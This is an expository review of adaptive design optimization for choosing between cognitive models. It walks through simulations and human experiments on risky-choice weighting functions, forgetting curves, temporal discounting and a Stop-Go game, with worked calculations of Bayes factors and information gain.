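An experimenter who studies risk has far more possible questions than one who studies forgetting, and most of them are useless for telling models apart. Cavagnaro, Gonzalez and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments*, used simulations to validate ADO on expected utility and three rivals to it:

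- Weighted expected utility gives each prize a weight of its own, so that a very bad prize, for instance, can count for more than its probability.
- Original prospect theory, from 1979, transforms the probability of each prize separately.
- Cumulative prospect theory, from 1992, transforms the chance of getting at least a given prize. This prevents the theory from ever preferring a gamble that is worse in every respect.

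The same researchers also compared the choices that two particular weighting functions predict for 5,940 pairs of gambles. The predictions differed for only 201 pairs. An experimenter who drew 30 pairs at random would get, on average, about one that could distinguish the two functions, and more than a third of the time would get none.

Three simulations illustrate how ADO finds such pairs. They compared only two models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with the Tversky–Kahneman weighting function. All the gambles offered the same three prizes with different probabilities. The simulated person valued the middle prize at 0.5, on a scale where the worst prize was worth 0 and the best was worth 1. When prospect theory generated the choices, the weighting parameter γ was 0.71.

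The method has to find questions whose answers can distinguish the models, such as the following pair, which is of a kind Maurice Allais used against expected utility in 1953. The person first chooses between the middle prize for sure and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the worst prize, 80 percent of the middle one and 10 percent of the best. The experimenter then replaces an 80 percent chance of the middle prize with the worst prize in both options, which leaves a 20 percent chance of the middle prize against a 10 percent chance of the best. Under expected utility, this lowers the value of both options by the same amount, so the person should choose the same way both times, whatever the middle prize is worth to them. The Tversky–Kahneman form values the sure prize at 0.50 and the gamble at 0.48 in the first question, but at 0.13 and 0.17 after the replacement. It therefore predicts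 that the person will choose the sure prize in the first question and the 10 percent chance of the best prize in the second.

Researchers plot these gambles in a triangle, with the chance of the worst prize along the bottom and the chance of the best prize up the side. Under expected utility, lines that connect equally attractive gambles are parallel. In the first simulation, the Tversky–Kahneman form generated 30 error-free choices. ADO settled on pairs that show the lines getting steeper from right to left, as this form predicts, although nobody had programmed it to test for that pattern. When expected utility generated the choices, ADO picked different pairs, which in effect tested whether the lines were parallel across the whole triangle.

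The third simulation again used the Tversky–Kahneman form but reversed each choice with a probability of 25 percent. ADO chose gambles in the same pattern but with more variation. The probability of the true model still converged, though more slowly and with temporary drops.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much errors slow discrimination. Suppose the two models have known parameters and predict opposite choices. Without errors, one answer identifies the correct model. With a 25 percent error rate, each answer triples the odds of the model that predicted it, but about a quarter of the answers favor the wrong model. A model's posterior probability passes 0.95 once it leads by three answers, which takes five or six questions on average.

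### From two candidates to five

The researchers then tested whether the 30 answers from the simulation with errors would also identify the true model among more candidates. They added three weighting functions, two by the economist Drazen Prelec and one called linear in log odds, gave each of the five candidates a starting probability of 0.20, and updated on the same questions and answers. The Tversky–Kahneman form, which had generated the data, had a final probability of 0.29.

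The three added models must have received nearly all of the remaining 0.71 of the probability, an average of about 0.24 each. Expected utility cannot have received much of it, because the Bayes factor between two models depends only on those two models' predictions, so the answers were as strong evidence against expected utility as before.

The newcomers did so well because they can bend in much the same way as the true function. The one-parameter Prelec function is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^r), and the log-odds function is w(p) = s·p^r / [s·p^r + (1 − p)^r]. With suitable parameters, they give these decision weights:

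| Probability | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.71 | Prelec, r = 0.703 | Log odds, r = 0.667, s = 0.859 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.115 | 0.108 |
| 0.10 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| 0.50 | 0.461 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 0.90 | 0.788 | 0.814 | 0.788 |
| 0.95 | 0.861 | 0.883 | 0.860 |

All three weighting functions predict the sure thing and then the long shot in the Allais questions, so those answers are strong evidence against expected utility but don't help in choosing among the three. To separate Prelec's function from the true one, the Tversky–Kahneman form, the experimenter has to use the gap between them at high probabilities. If the first question offers a 13 percent chance of the best prize and a 77 percent chance of the middle one, the gamble is worth 0.492 under the Tversky–Kahneman form and 0.503 under Prelec's. The sure thing is worth 0.5, so the Tversky–Kahneman form favors the sure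 thing and Prelec's favors the gamble. While expected utility was the only rival, this question was no more useful for ADO than many others. Even this question does not separate the true function from the log-odds function, which can stay within about 0.003 of it at every probability from 0.01 to 0.99.

Noise explains some of the weak result, since the reanalysis used the answers with errors. But noise alone did not make identification impossible. At a 25 percent error rate, one answer can carry at most 0.19 bits, so 30 answers can carry up to 5.7 bits, and picking one of five equally likely models takes 2.3 bits. The questions were poorly suited to distinguishing among the larger set of models. When the researchers included the other weighting functions as candidates from the start, ADO chose questions that identified the generating function conclusively.

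This somewhat supports the advice of Cavagnaro and colleagues, in their report on the memory experiments, to include every serious competing model before the first trial. They recommend ADO for confirmatory work, once earlier research has narrowed the field to a few strong models, and advise against using it to explore. If someone proposes another model later, the experimenter can reanalyze the existing responses, as here, but may have to collect new ones.

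### Assumptions that the simulations share

In all these simulations, one of the candidates was the true model, so they don't show what ADO does when every candidate is wrong. The forgetting data that counted against all 105 of Rubin and Wenzel's functions suggest that this could realistically happen in practice.

The priors also have to be reasonable. Sanchez and colleagues warn that completely uninformative priors spread out every model's predictions so much that no question stands out, and they suggest starting with a few trials of an ordinary design. Sloman and colleagues have run simulations with a prior that deliberately does not match the population. The models here also had response probabilities that a computer can calculate directly. The method in *Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) removes this requirement.

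The assumption about errors probably overstates the method's performance most for gambles. The simulation with errors gave every choice the same 25 percent chance of reversal, however close the two options were. Under that rule, a question for which the gamble is worth 0.492 under one weighting function and 0.503 under the other is as informative as any, and the answer provides 0.19 bits about whether the Tversky–Kahneman or the Prelec function is true. Under the logistic rule, people choose almost at random when two options are nearly equal. If a difference of 0.1 in value leads people to choose the better option 73 percent of the time, the same answer provides about 0.0006 bits, roughly 300 times less. Distinguishing similar weighting functions would then take far more than 30 trials.

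The researchers note that if errors depended on value, repeating a question would also give information about the utilities, because the frequency of each choice would show how strongly the person prefers it. In one simulation that kept repeating a standard set of gambles known as HILO, the model probabilities stopped changing, and the researchers suspect that the constant error rate was the reason. They did not adopt value-dependent errors because they would have had to assume a particular formula for the errors and estimate its parameters along with everything else.

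## Experiments on memory: four runs, two clear answers

In 2009, Cavagnaro and colleagues became the first to use ADO to discriminate models of forgetting with human participants. Unlike simulated participants, real people may not forget exactly as any of the models predicts. The experiment compared the power, exponential and hyperbolic models in a laboratory memory task and was run four times, each time with new people. Two runs clearly favored the power model, and the other two did not rule out any of the three.

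### The task

Undergraduates did a variant of the Brown–Peterson procedure, which psychologists have used since the late 1950s to measure forgetting over seconds. On each trial, six common one-syllable nouns appeared on a screen at two words per second, and the participant had five seconds to rehearse them. Other words then appeared, one per second, until the delay was over, and the participant had to say each one aloud, which made it hard to keep rehearsing the list. The participant then had up to a minute to type the nouns they remembered, and only correctly typed words counted.

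Each run had five stages with a different person at each, so 20 people took part. Before each stage, the computer chose three delays between 1 and 40 seconds. The person studied nine lists at each delay, which gave 54 words to recall per delay, 162 per person and 810 per run. After each stage, the researchers updated the probabilities of the models and their parameters, and used the updated probabilities as the starting point for the next person. They carried nothing over between runs.

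The first priors came from older data. In *On the Form of Forgetting* (1991), Wixted and Ebbesen reported that a power function described forgetting better than five alternatives, including the exponential and the hyperbolic. This held for people recalling words, people recognizing faces, and pigeons choosing the stimulus they had just seen. The Ohio State group modeled its task closely on one of these experiments. For each formula, it took the best-fitting parameters of that experiment's individual participants and gave each parameter a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with the same mean and variance. The priors therefore described how much people differ from one another.

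### Two runs that began alike

At the start, each model had a probability of one third. In both Experiment 2 and Experiment 3, the computer first chose delays of 1, 7 and 12 seconds, over which the power model predicted a much steeper decline than the other two. The first person's memory did decline steeply in each run, and the power model became the most probable.

| Run and person | Delays in seconds | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
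|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, first person | 1, 7, 12 | 0.584 | 0.107 | 0.309 |
| Experiment 2, second person | 1, 11, 36 | 0.911 | 0.010 | 0.079 |
| Experiment 3, first person | 1, 7, 12 | 0.543 | 0.173 | 0.284 |
| Experiment 3, second person | 1, 9, 35 | 0.098 | 0.336 | 0.566 |

The first person's scores narrowed down each model's parameters, so its predictions for the second person covered a much smaller range. In both runs, the computer kept the 1-second delay and moved the longest delay to about 35 seconds. Power and exponential curves that agree over the first 12 seconds differ at that delay.

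The second person in Experiment 2 remembered more words than the second person in Experiment 3, especially at the longest delay. The second person's answers multiplied the odds of the power model against the hyperbolic model by about 6 in Experiment 2 and divided them by about 11 in Experiment 3. Although the two people answered nearly the same questions, their answers gave fairly strong evidence for opposite conclusions.

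### How the runs ended

The table below shows the models' probabilities after all five people. The last column gives the remaining entropy, which starts at 1.58 bits for three equally likely models.

| Run | Power | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.093 | 0.525 | 0.382 | 1.34 |
| Experiment 2 | 0.886 | 0.029 | 0.085 | 0.61 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.507 | 1.44 |
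| Experiment 4 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.992 for the power model in Experiment 4, and it seems to have swapped the Bayes factors against the two rivals. The figures here follow its table.)

In Experiment 2, the Bayes factors for the power model are 30.6 over the exponential and 10.4 over the hyperbolic. Cavagnaro and colleagues call this strong evidence, using a scale by the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which "strong" begins at 10, so the second figure is just above the threshold. Experiment 4 provides much stronger evidence, with factors of roughly 1,000 and 330. Experiments 1 and 3 don't provide enough evidence to discard a model. The exponential model leads the power model by a factor of 5.6 in Experiment 1, and the hyperbolic leads it by about 3.4 in Experiment 3.

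Oddly, the last three people in Experiments 2 and 3 had almost no net effect on the results, although they gave 486 answers in each experiment to questions chosen to discriminate between the models. In Experiment 2, their answers lowered the power model's probability from 0.911 to 0.886 and raised the total uncertainty slightly, from 0.48 to 0.61 bits. In Experiment 3, they moved no model's probability by more than 0.06. In the 2009 simulation by Cavagnaro and colleagues, which had two candidate models, ADO raised one model's probability above 0.95 after 90 answers in all. With people and three candidates, it did so in only one of four runs, each with 810 answers.

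If we assume that everyone forgets according to the same formula, but let each run have its own parameters, we can combine the four runs by multiplying their Bayes factors. The product favors the power model by about 2,400 to 1 over the exponential and 250 to 1 over the hyperbolic. Almost all of this evidence comes from Experiment 4, which tested five undergraduates. Without it, the power model leads the exponential by only 2.4 to 1 and slightly trails the hyperbolic.

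### Could it be chance?

Even when a model is true, some runs will favor a rival. If the power model is true, the Bayes factor for a given rival over it averages exactly 1 over many runs, so a factor of k or more can occur in at most one run in k. This limit is 18 percent for the result of Experiment 1 and 30 percent for that of Experiment 3. The real frequencies may be lower, but limits this high don't make the power model implausible.

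The same limit is much lower for the rival models. A result like Experiment 4 would occur at most about once in a thousand runs if the exponential model were true, and at most about three times in a thousand if the hyperbolic model were true. So if one formula holds for everyone and the analysis describes the noise correctly, the power model is the best explanation of all four runs, including the two that leaned against it, and the inconsistency would be ordinary bad luck. But both conditions are doubtful.

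The models treat the 54 words at each delay as 54 independent tests, but the words came in nine lists of six, and someone whose attention lapses during a list may forget most of its words. If the correlation between words on the same list were 0.2, the variance of a score would double, and 54 words would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The factor of 11 against the power model in Experiment 3 would then shrink to about 3.3.

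Cavagnaro and colleagues worry that, in general, if people vary more than the models allow, an extreme score that is only noise can count as evidence for the wrong model. Their data give this worry limited support. The scatter in the scores was high, but it was consistent with independent tests and no greater than in the older data used to set the priors. At the second stage of Experiments 2 and 3, though, the scatter was close to the upper limit of what independent tests would produce.

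### Five people treated as one

The other condition is the more serious problem, because the updating rule treated each run as if one person had completed all five stages. After the first person, the computer narrowed the parameters to values that fit that person, then used those values to assess the second.

If two people with equal true ability are each tested on 54 words at the same delay, where recall is around 50 percent, their scores will differ by more than 19 percentage points about 5 percent of the time by chance alone. If true ability varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gap that large occurs about 27 percent of the time. An analysis that assumes all the data come from one person can't attribute such gaps to differences in ability, so it may instead favor a different shape for the curve.

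This can favor a particular wrong model as well as add noise. Suppose two people both forget exponentially, one slowly (b = 0.02 per second) and one very fast (b = 0.3), with a = 0.85 for both. Each studies enough lists to be tested on 54 words at delays of 1, 11 and 36 seconds, and recalls the number of words the formula predicts, rounded to the nearest whole word.

| Words recalled | 1 second | 11 seconds | 36 seconds |
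|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forgetter, of 54 | 45 | 37 | 22 |
| Fast forgetter, of 54 | 34 | 2 | 0 |
| Both together, of 108 | 79 | 39 | 22 |
| Best power curve, of 108 | 79 | 37 | 23 |
| Best exponential curve, of 108 | 75 | 49 | 17 |

The updating rule assumes that both people have the same parameters, so the posterior depends only on the total recalled at each delay, not on the fact that one person recalled 37 words after 11 seconds and the other recalled 2. These totals are about 20 times as probable under the best power curve as under the best exponential curve, although neither person in the example forgets along a power curve.

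The two forgetters are deliberately very different, and real undergraduates probably differ less. But the error favors the power model, just as it does when researchers average exponential curves. So differences between people may explain why Experiments 1 and 3 were inconclusive, but they also weaken the evidence from Experiments 2 and 4.

The experimenter can easily fix part of the problem by carrying the model probabilities over to each new person but resetting the parameters to their original priors, which already describe how people differ. (With a hierarchical prior, the spread between people can also be estimated from the participants themselves.) After a reset, however, the computer would choose delays for each new person with almost no information about how fast that person forgets. The second person would get delays much like the first person's, and most of the benefit of adapting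 would disappear, because ADO gains most from an answer when the next question goes to the same person.

### Perhaps people really do forget differently

Cavagnaro and colleagues also suggest that an exponential or hyperbolic function may best describe how a minority of people retain information. If so, no single formula is right for everyone, and an experiment that happened to recruit more of that minority would produce a different result.

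The four runs cannot test this idea. Each person was tested at only three delays, and a curve with two free parameters can pass close to three points without having the right shape. The evidence about shape came mostly from combining data from different people, which is the step in doubt. Cavagnaro and colleagues therefore propose testing the same person at every stage. This should reduce the variation between people if that variation is uninteresting, or show who follows which formula if people follow different ones.

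Doing so would have required other decisions that the algorithm left to the researchers, who had set the number of delays per stage and the number of lists at each delay by hand. Testing one delay per stage would have let the computer adapt more often, but with a new person at each stage, covering the same number of delays would have required many more people. Using one person throughout mostly avoids this problem.

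### The within-person experiment

Cavagnaro, Pitt and Myung published the follow-up, *Model discrimination through adaptive experimentation*, in 2011. This time ADO adapted the delays to each participant over a series of stages, and the researchers compared it with two methods that did not adapt. ADO decisively favored the power model over the exponential model, and it separated the two better than either comparison method. The researchers attributed part of this success to ADO's ability to adjust to differences between individuals.

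This does much to resolve the inconsistency of 2009. The result cannot come from combining fast and slow forgetters in one sequence, which was the best reason to distrust the earlier support for the power model. It also fits the view that the mixed results came from using a chain of different people, not from a general weakness of ADO. But the experiment did not include the hyperbolic model, which had finished first in Experiment 3 and might have beaten the power model for some people.

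Testing one person still averages over words, and words differ too. The two rows in the table of slow and fast forgetters could equally be two kinds of word in one person's memory, say vivid nouns and dull ones. The person's overall score would then follow something close to a power curve even if each memory's chance of surviving fell exponentially. *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates* (2025) argues on related grounds that the curve of average recall should not be read as the rate at which individual memories are forgotten. The 2011 experiment is good evidence about the curve of average recall, but much weaker evidence about the rate for individual memories.

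### Later work on the form of forgetting

Cavagnaro and colleagues recommend ADO for choosing among a few strong candidates, but later research makes their list of 2009 look rather short.

One missing candidate is a curve that levels off above zero, since all three formulas predict that recall eventually falls to nothing. In their 28-day study, Averell and Heathcote found that retention leveled off above chance in every analysis, and concluded that some memories were effectively permanent after quite brief study. Such a floor could greatly affect a comparison between the power and exponential models. For example, an exponential that starts at 0.75 and declines at a rate of 0.133 per second towards a floor of 0.20 stays within about 0.05 of the power curve with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4 from 1 to 40 seconds. An ordinary exponential fits that curve much less closely. If people forget exponentially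 down to a floor, comparing the power curve with only the ordinary exponential will favor the power curve, and more data will strengthen that mistaken result. A floor measured over days may not exist within 40 seconds, but the 2009 comparison had no way to detect one.

Radvansky and colleagues compared five two-parameter functions across 916 data sets and were surprised that the power function was not most often the best fit. The logarithmic, the linear, and an exponential in the square root of time best captured the widest range of data, but none of these was among the three candidates of 2009. A substantial number of data sets showed no loss over time, or even improvement.

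The survey is broad but not very precise. The data sets that showed forgetting and passed its quality check covered fewer than five delays on average, and the ranking uses the share of variance explained, which does not account for how easily one function imitates another. The survey's analysis of when each function fits best is more useful for judging the ADO experiments. Radvansky and colleagues found that power functions fitted best when people had studied the material once, the material was simple, and the delays were short. The Ohio State task had all three features, so its support for the power model is consistent with the survey, but there is little reason to extend that result to a novel read last year or to facts somebody has studied repeatedly. Earlier work from the same laboratory found that well-learned information fades linearly. The proposed explanation is that people can rebuild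 a well-learned memory from the parts that remain, even if those parts disappear along a power curve.

Even where the power function fits best, its errors can be systematic. In the first experiment of *Effect of levels-of-processing on rates of forgetting*, people took recognition tests after four different delays. The power function fit better than the logarithmic, exponential and linear functions for both deeply and shallowly processed words, explaining 45 and 44 percent of the variance. Yet in both cases the fitted curve was too high at 30 minutes and too low at 24 hours. Random noise would be unlikely to produce the same pattern of errors twice, so the true curve probably has a somewhat different shape.

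*Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* is more skeptical about the whole enterprise. Several quite different functions came close to the trend in its data when given suitable parameters, and the paper expresses doubt that their forms have any psychological meaning. It also suggests that the logarithm may have fit well in the past partly because researchers customarily space tests evenly on a logarithmic scale. ADO has a small advantage here because its adaptive delays don't have to follow that spacing. But it introduces its own bias, because the computer picks delays that separate the listed candidates and may not test the delays where all of them fail.

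Researchers still treat the shape of the forgetting curve as an open question when they study new material. *Between the lines*, a study of how cultural knowledge affects memory for prose, fitted power, exponential, logarithmic and linear functions to recall at three delays and kept whichever predicted best. Work on ADO has sometimes assumed the power function, as Sloman and colleagues do in their memory simulations, where they use ADO only to estimate a and b. The evidence from 2009 and 2011 makes that assumption reasonable for short lists and delays of seconds.

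## Experiments on choices about risk and delay: people differ, and every model falls short

A person can make dozens of choices between gambles or delayed payments in a few minutes, so the computer can run the whole ADO loop on one participant instead of spreading it across several, as the 2009 memory experiment did. Each participant gets a separate result, which lets researchers check whether one formula describes everybody, and no formula did in the experiments on risk and delay.

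### Five ways to weight a probability

In 2013, Cavagnaro and colleagues followed their simulations with an experiment in which people chose between gambles, to learn how people turn probabilities into decision weights. They compared the same five models as in the simulations: expected utility, the Tversky–Kahneman function, Prelec's one-parameter and two-parameter functions, and the log-odds function. All the gambles offered gains. The computer never offered a pair in which one gamble was better in every respect, because all five models predict the same choice for such pairs.

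Every gamble used the same three prizes, so the analysis needs only one number to describe how a person values money, namely where the middle prize lies in value between the worst and the best. If the amounts varied freely, the analysis would need a formula for the value of money, and the choice of formula affects which weighting function looks best. Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of cumulative prospect theory to choice data, each combining a value formula, a weighting function and a rule for noise, and found that the parts interact. The best version used a power function for money, a weighting function by Prelec and the logistic rule.

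The participants differed in which function described them. The two most common winners were the functions with two parameters, the log-odds function and Prelec's longer form:

w(p) = exp(−s(−ln p)^r)

Here r sets how strongly the curve bends and s sets how high it lies. Prelec's one-parameter form fixes s at 1, so every curve crosses the line w(p) = p at a probability of 0.37, and the weight of a 50 percent chance cannot fall below 0.37. Some people distrust gambles in general and treat a 50 percent chance as if it were one in three, which no value of r can produce. The Tversky–Kahneman function can match that weight, but its single parameter then distorts the rest of the curve. The table compares the three functions that can match such a person at 50 percent.

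| Probability | Log odds, r = 0.6, s = 0.5 | Two-parameter Prelec, r = 0.554, s = 1.346 | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| 0.10 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.197 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| 0.90 | 0.651 | 0.679 | 0.559 |

If the log-odds column is correct, the Tversky–Kahneman curve gives a 1 percent chance three times its proper weight and a 90 percent chance well under its proper weight. A few well-chosen gambles can expose errors of that size, which probably explains much of the success of the two-parameter functions. The first two columns stay within 0.03 of each other. We therefore learn something substantial about a person when either two-parameter function beats a one-parameter function, but much less when one beats the other, since two participants best fit by different two-parameter functions may weight probabilities in almost the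 same way.

In the simulations, ADO could settle even this finer question when one of the candidate functions generated the choices, but it may not do so with people, because a person may use neither function.

### When the worse fit wins

For two participants, expected utility finished with the highest probability even though another function fitted their choices better. Both two-parameter functions reduce to expected utility when r = 1 and s = 1, so with their best parameters they never fit worse than it does. But the Bayes factor averages each function's fit over its whole prior, which penalizes flexibility.

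Suppose the best log-odds curves make a person's choices five times as probable as expected utility does, but these curves occupy only 5 percent of the prior range, and the others fit so badly that they add nothing. The average probability under the log-odds model is then 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 times the probability under expected utility, which favors expected utility by four to one.

This result depends on how wide the researcher makes the priors. Cavagnaro and colleagues let r and s in the log-odds function take any value from 0 to 2 with equal probability. They justified the upper limit by citing the largest published estimates they could find, 1.59 for r and 1.40 for s. If both ranges in the example were half as wide but still contained all the good curves, those curves would fill 20 percent of the prior and the models would tie. A win for expected utility therefore means only that any distortion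 of probabilities was too small, in that set of answers, to justify two more parameters, not that the person treats probabilities at face value.

Cavagnaro and colleagues recomputed everyone's results with a sixth model, which treats every choice as a coin flip. Adding it changed the outcome for only one person, a third participant, for whom it reached a probability of 0.47. If all six models started out equally likely, the coin-flip model predicted this person's choices about 4.4 times as well as the five theories did on average. The researchers suggest that the participant may have misunderstood the instructions, paid no attention, or chosen at random.

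Without the coin-flipping model, the same data would have produced a ranking of five weighting functions for someone who perhaps used none of them. Including such a model takes very little effort and catches the worst cases. Outperforming it is a very weak test, though, and the theories that best fit the other participants could pass and still be wrong in important ways.

### Theories that are further apart

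*Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020) compares six whole theories of risky choice, rather than closely related weighting functions. Thirty choices per person were enough to classify most participants reliably. They either chose by expected value, meaning the average payoff in money, or followed one of two variants of prospect theory.

The 30 choices are consistent with the size of the differences between the models. A 5 percent chance of 100 dollars is worth 5 dollars by expected value and about 13 dollars to the prospect-theory chooser described earlier, with γ = 0.6 and no curvature for money. When both candidates are versions of prospect theory, few questions separate the two models this clearly.

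BROAD also chooses its questions by a different rule, called EC2 (equivalence class edge cutting), which is designed to handle noisy answers. A theory with fixed parameters predicts an exact series of 30 answers, but people make mistakes. With up to three mistakes, that one theory is compatible with 4,526 possible series. An algorithm that tried to identify the exact series would waste questions on locating the mistakes. EC2 therefore groups each theory with all its noisy versions and selects questions only to identify the right group.

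To score questions, the computer draws a line, or edge, between every two versions that belong to different groups. The weight of an edge is the product of the two versions' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge when it rules out the version at either end, and the computer asks the question that should cut the most weight on average. Versions of the same theory are in the same group and have no edges between them, so telling them apart adds nothing to a question's score.

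With six equally likely theories and no noise, there are 15 edges of equal weight between pairs of theories. A question on which three theories predict one answer and three predict the other always leaves three edges, so it cuts 12. A question that separates one theory from the other five cuts all 15 edges one time in six and five otherwise, for an average of 6.7. The first question also has higher mutual information, at 1 bit compared with 0.65 bits.

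EC2 has an advantage called adaptive submodularity, which means that the average value of asking a question never rises as other answers come in. This property lets researchers prove a limit on how far the one-step rule can fall short of the best plan. It also saves computing time. A question's old score is an upper limit on its current one, so the computer can rescore the most promising questions first and skip any whose old score is below the best new score. Mutual information about the model lacks this property. In the earlier discounting example, the choice between £13 now and £100 in 120 days becomes a better question once the experimenter knows the person's half-value delay.

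Adaptive questions also let participants answer strategically. If the experimenter pays out on one of the choices, a participant might refuse a gamble they like in the hope that the computer will offer better ones later. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* considered whether people should and could do this, and found little evidence that they did.

### Delay: estimate first, discriminate later

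Cavagnaro, Aranovich, McClure, Pitt and Myung tested six popular discounting models in *On the functional form of temporal discounting* (2016). Hyperbolic discounting was the dominant account at the time, but researchers had not agreed on which model was most accurate. The team first compared ADO with several non-adaptive designs in simulation, then ran the experiment with people.

Participants made 80 choices. The computer chose the first 60 questions to estimate the models' parameters and only the last 20 to discriminate between the models.

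Using three quarters of a model-discrimination experiment for estimation can make sense because a question's value for discrimination depends heavily on what the experimenter already knows about the person. In the earlier worked example, uncertainty about the half-value delay cut a good question's yield by more than half, and a real experiment starts with far more uncertainty. The one-step rule for discrimination also assigns almost no value to questions that would only reduce this uncertainty. A separate estimation phase makes the computer ask them anyway, which provides some of the benefit of planning ahead without the computation. It also reduces the influence of bad priors.

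The first 60 answers also help discriminate between the models, because they change the models' probabilities. Singling out one of six equally likely models takes 2.6 bits. At 0.2 bits each, the 20 questions that follow would provide 4 bits, although in practice each question yields less as the leading model becomes more probable.

The 60:20 split is still a judgment. Someone whose choices are very consistent may reveal their parameters in 15 questions and then answer another 45 that refine the estimates. Total entropy, which counts both kinds of information, would let the computer determine when to switch from one aim to the other.

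### Impatience that grows

The experiment did not identify a single best model. Cavagnaro reports that none of the six adequately described the full range of behavior across participants. According to the published study, a general model must allow for both people whose impatience decreases with delay and people whose impatience increases.

Impatience here means the share of a reward's remaining value that a person loses by waiting one more day. The best-known discounting formulas differ mainly in how this share changes as the delay grows. The table gives the value of a reward at delay t as a fraction of its value with no delay.

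| Model | Value at delay t | Impatience as the delay grows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−kt) | Constant |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt) | Falls |
| Generalized hyperbolic | 1/(1 + kt)^c | Falls |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | β·e^(−kt) for any delay, 1 for none | One drop in value at the start, then constant |
| Double exponential | ω·e^(−at) + (1 − ω)·e^(−bt) | Falls |
| Constant sensitivity | e^(−(kt)^c) | Falls if c is below 1, rises if c is above 1 |

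With the usual limits on the parameters (such as β below 1), only the last formula can produce rising impatience. Economists and psychologists built most of the others to explain why people are especially impatient about the immediate future, so they had little reason to allow for the opposite.

Suppose three people each consider £100 in 120 days to be worth £50 now. One discounts hyperbolically, one exponentially, and one by the constant-sensitivity formula with c = 2.

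| Delay of the £100 | Hyperbolic | Exponential | Constant sensitivity, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | £80 | £84 | £96 |
| 120 days | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| 240 days | £33 | £25 | £6 |

The third person hardly minds a month's wait but regards a payment eight months away as nearly worthless. This person chooses £100 in 30 days over £90 now. If the experimenter postpones both payments by 120 days, the £90 is worth £45 to this person and the £100 only £34, so they prefer the earlier payment. This reversal is the opposite of the one that made hyperbolic discounting famous, and no value of k in the hyperbolic formula can produce it.

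The constant-sensitivity formula can describe this person, but its single exponent applies to all delays, so impatience must either fall or rise across the whole range. The formula cannot describe someone who dislikes any wait, barely distinguishes one month from two, and then loses interest in anything after the end of the year.

Fitting the wrong formula to such people causes problems even for researchers who don't care which model is right. Suppose a clinic assumes hyperbolic discounting and measures k for the third person. A question about a 30-day delay gives a half-value delay of about 680 days, which suggests extraordinary patience, while a question about a 240-day delay gives 16 days. The estimate of k changes by a factor of more than 40 solely because the questions use different delays.

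Some researchers have since replaced fixed formulas for this task with a flexible curve, called a Gaussian process, which the computer fits while it chooses the questions. The curve captures patterns that the prominent models miss, but it describes how a person discounts without explaining why.

### A game, and the designs that experts chose

Researchers in these experiments compared the computer's questions with one another or with simple benchmarks. In *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) compared the computer's designs with those that specialists would choose. They took the task and the basic method from *Economical experiments*, in which El-Gamal and Palfrey selected games by expected information in the 1990s. In the 2018 study, the computer picks one design for a whole session and doesn't adapt it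 after each answer.

The Stop-Go game has two players and two possible states, a and b. Player 1 knows the state and Player 2 does not. Player 1 can stop, which pays each player 1 unit, or go, which leaves Player 2 to choose left or right. In state a, left pays Player 2 two units and right pays Player 1 an amount A. In state b, left pays Player 1 two units and right pays Player 2 the amount A. In each of these four outcomes, the other player gets nothing. The experimenter sets the probability of state a and the value of A, which is between 2 and 6 units. People played three rounds, with a new partner each time.

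There were three candidate models at first. In the Bayes–Nash model, both players reason correctly about each other, so Player 2 treats a "go" as a clue to the state. In the second model, Player 2 ignores the clue, and Player 1 knows that Player 2 ignores it. In the third, called fictitious play, people predict their opponents' moves from what opponents have done before.

Finding the best design takes a lot of computation even for this small game. Five pairs can produce 32,768 results in one round and about 35 trillion in three, and an exhaustive search must compute the probability of each under every model and every combination of parameters. Such a search took about 72 hours on a computing cluster for a version with only two players. Balietti and colleagues instead simulated 10,000 likely data sets for each design they examined and used a search algorithm to choose which design to examine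 next. Their method found the best design in about an hour on a laptop.

They also emailed 811 researchers, mostly in economics and behavioral science, described the game and four models (the three above and one introduced below), and asked which design would best separate the models. Only 55 finished the survey. Their suggestions were spread across the range, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. The most common suggestion was equally likely states with A = 6, the highest payment allowed. The computer also selected equally likely states, but with A just above 2, the cheapest design available.

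A short calculation shows why the cheap design is better, at least for separating the first two models. It leaves out errors and treats the two states as equally likely. If Player 2 ignores the clue, right is the better bet for any A above 2, so Player 1 never goes in state b. In the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, Player 1 goes in state b with probability 2/A, just often enough to make Player 2 indifferent between left and right. The equilibrium therefore predicts "go" in state b 33 percent of the time when A is 6 and nearly 100 percent of the time when A is barely above 2, while the other model predicts 0 percent in both cases. Higher stakes bring the two models' predictions closer together here, though they may also make participants pay more attention, as many economists believe.

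Balietti and colleagues ran five designs with online workers in January 2018, in groups of 14. These included the design the computer chose (with A rounded to 2, because participants wouldn't notice a difference of a thousandth of a unit), the design the experts favored, and El-Gamal and Palfrey's original design, which had A = 3.33. As the calculations had predicted, the models' likelihoods diverged most in the computer's design and the original one. The published version, *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (Balietti, Klein and Riedl, 2020), reports that the optimized design needed significantly less data than the experts' design to distinguish the models.

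Of the three models, Bayes–Nash performed best overall, but fictitious play did better in the experts' design. A good theory of the game should still work when the prize goes up, so the researchers added a fourth model, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which people tend to repeat choices that have been rewarded. This model beat the other three in all five designs.

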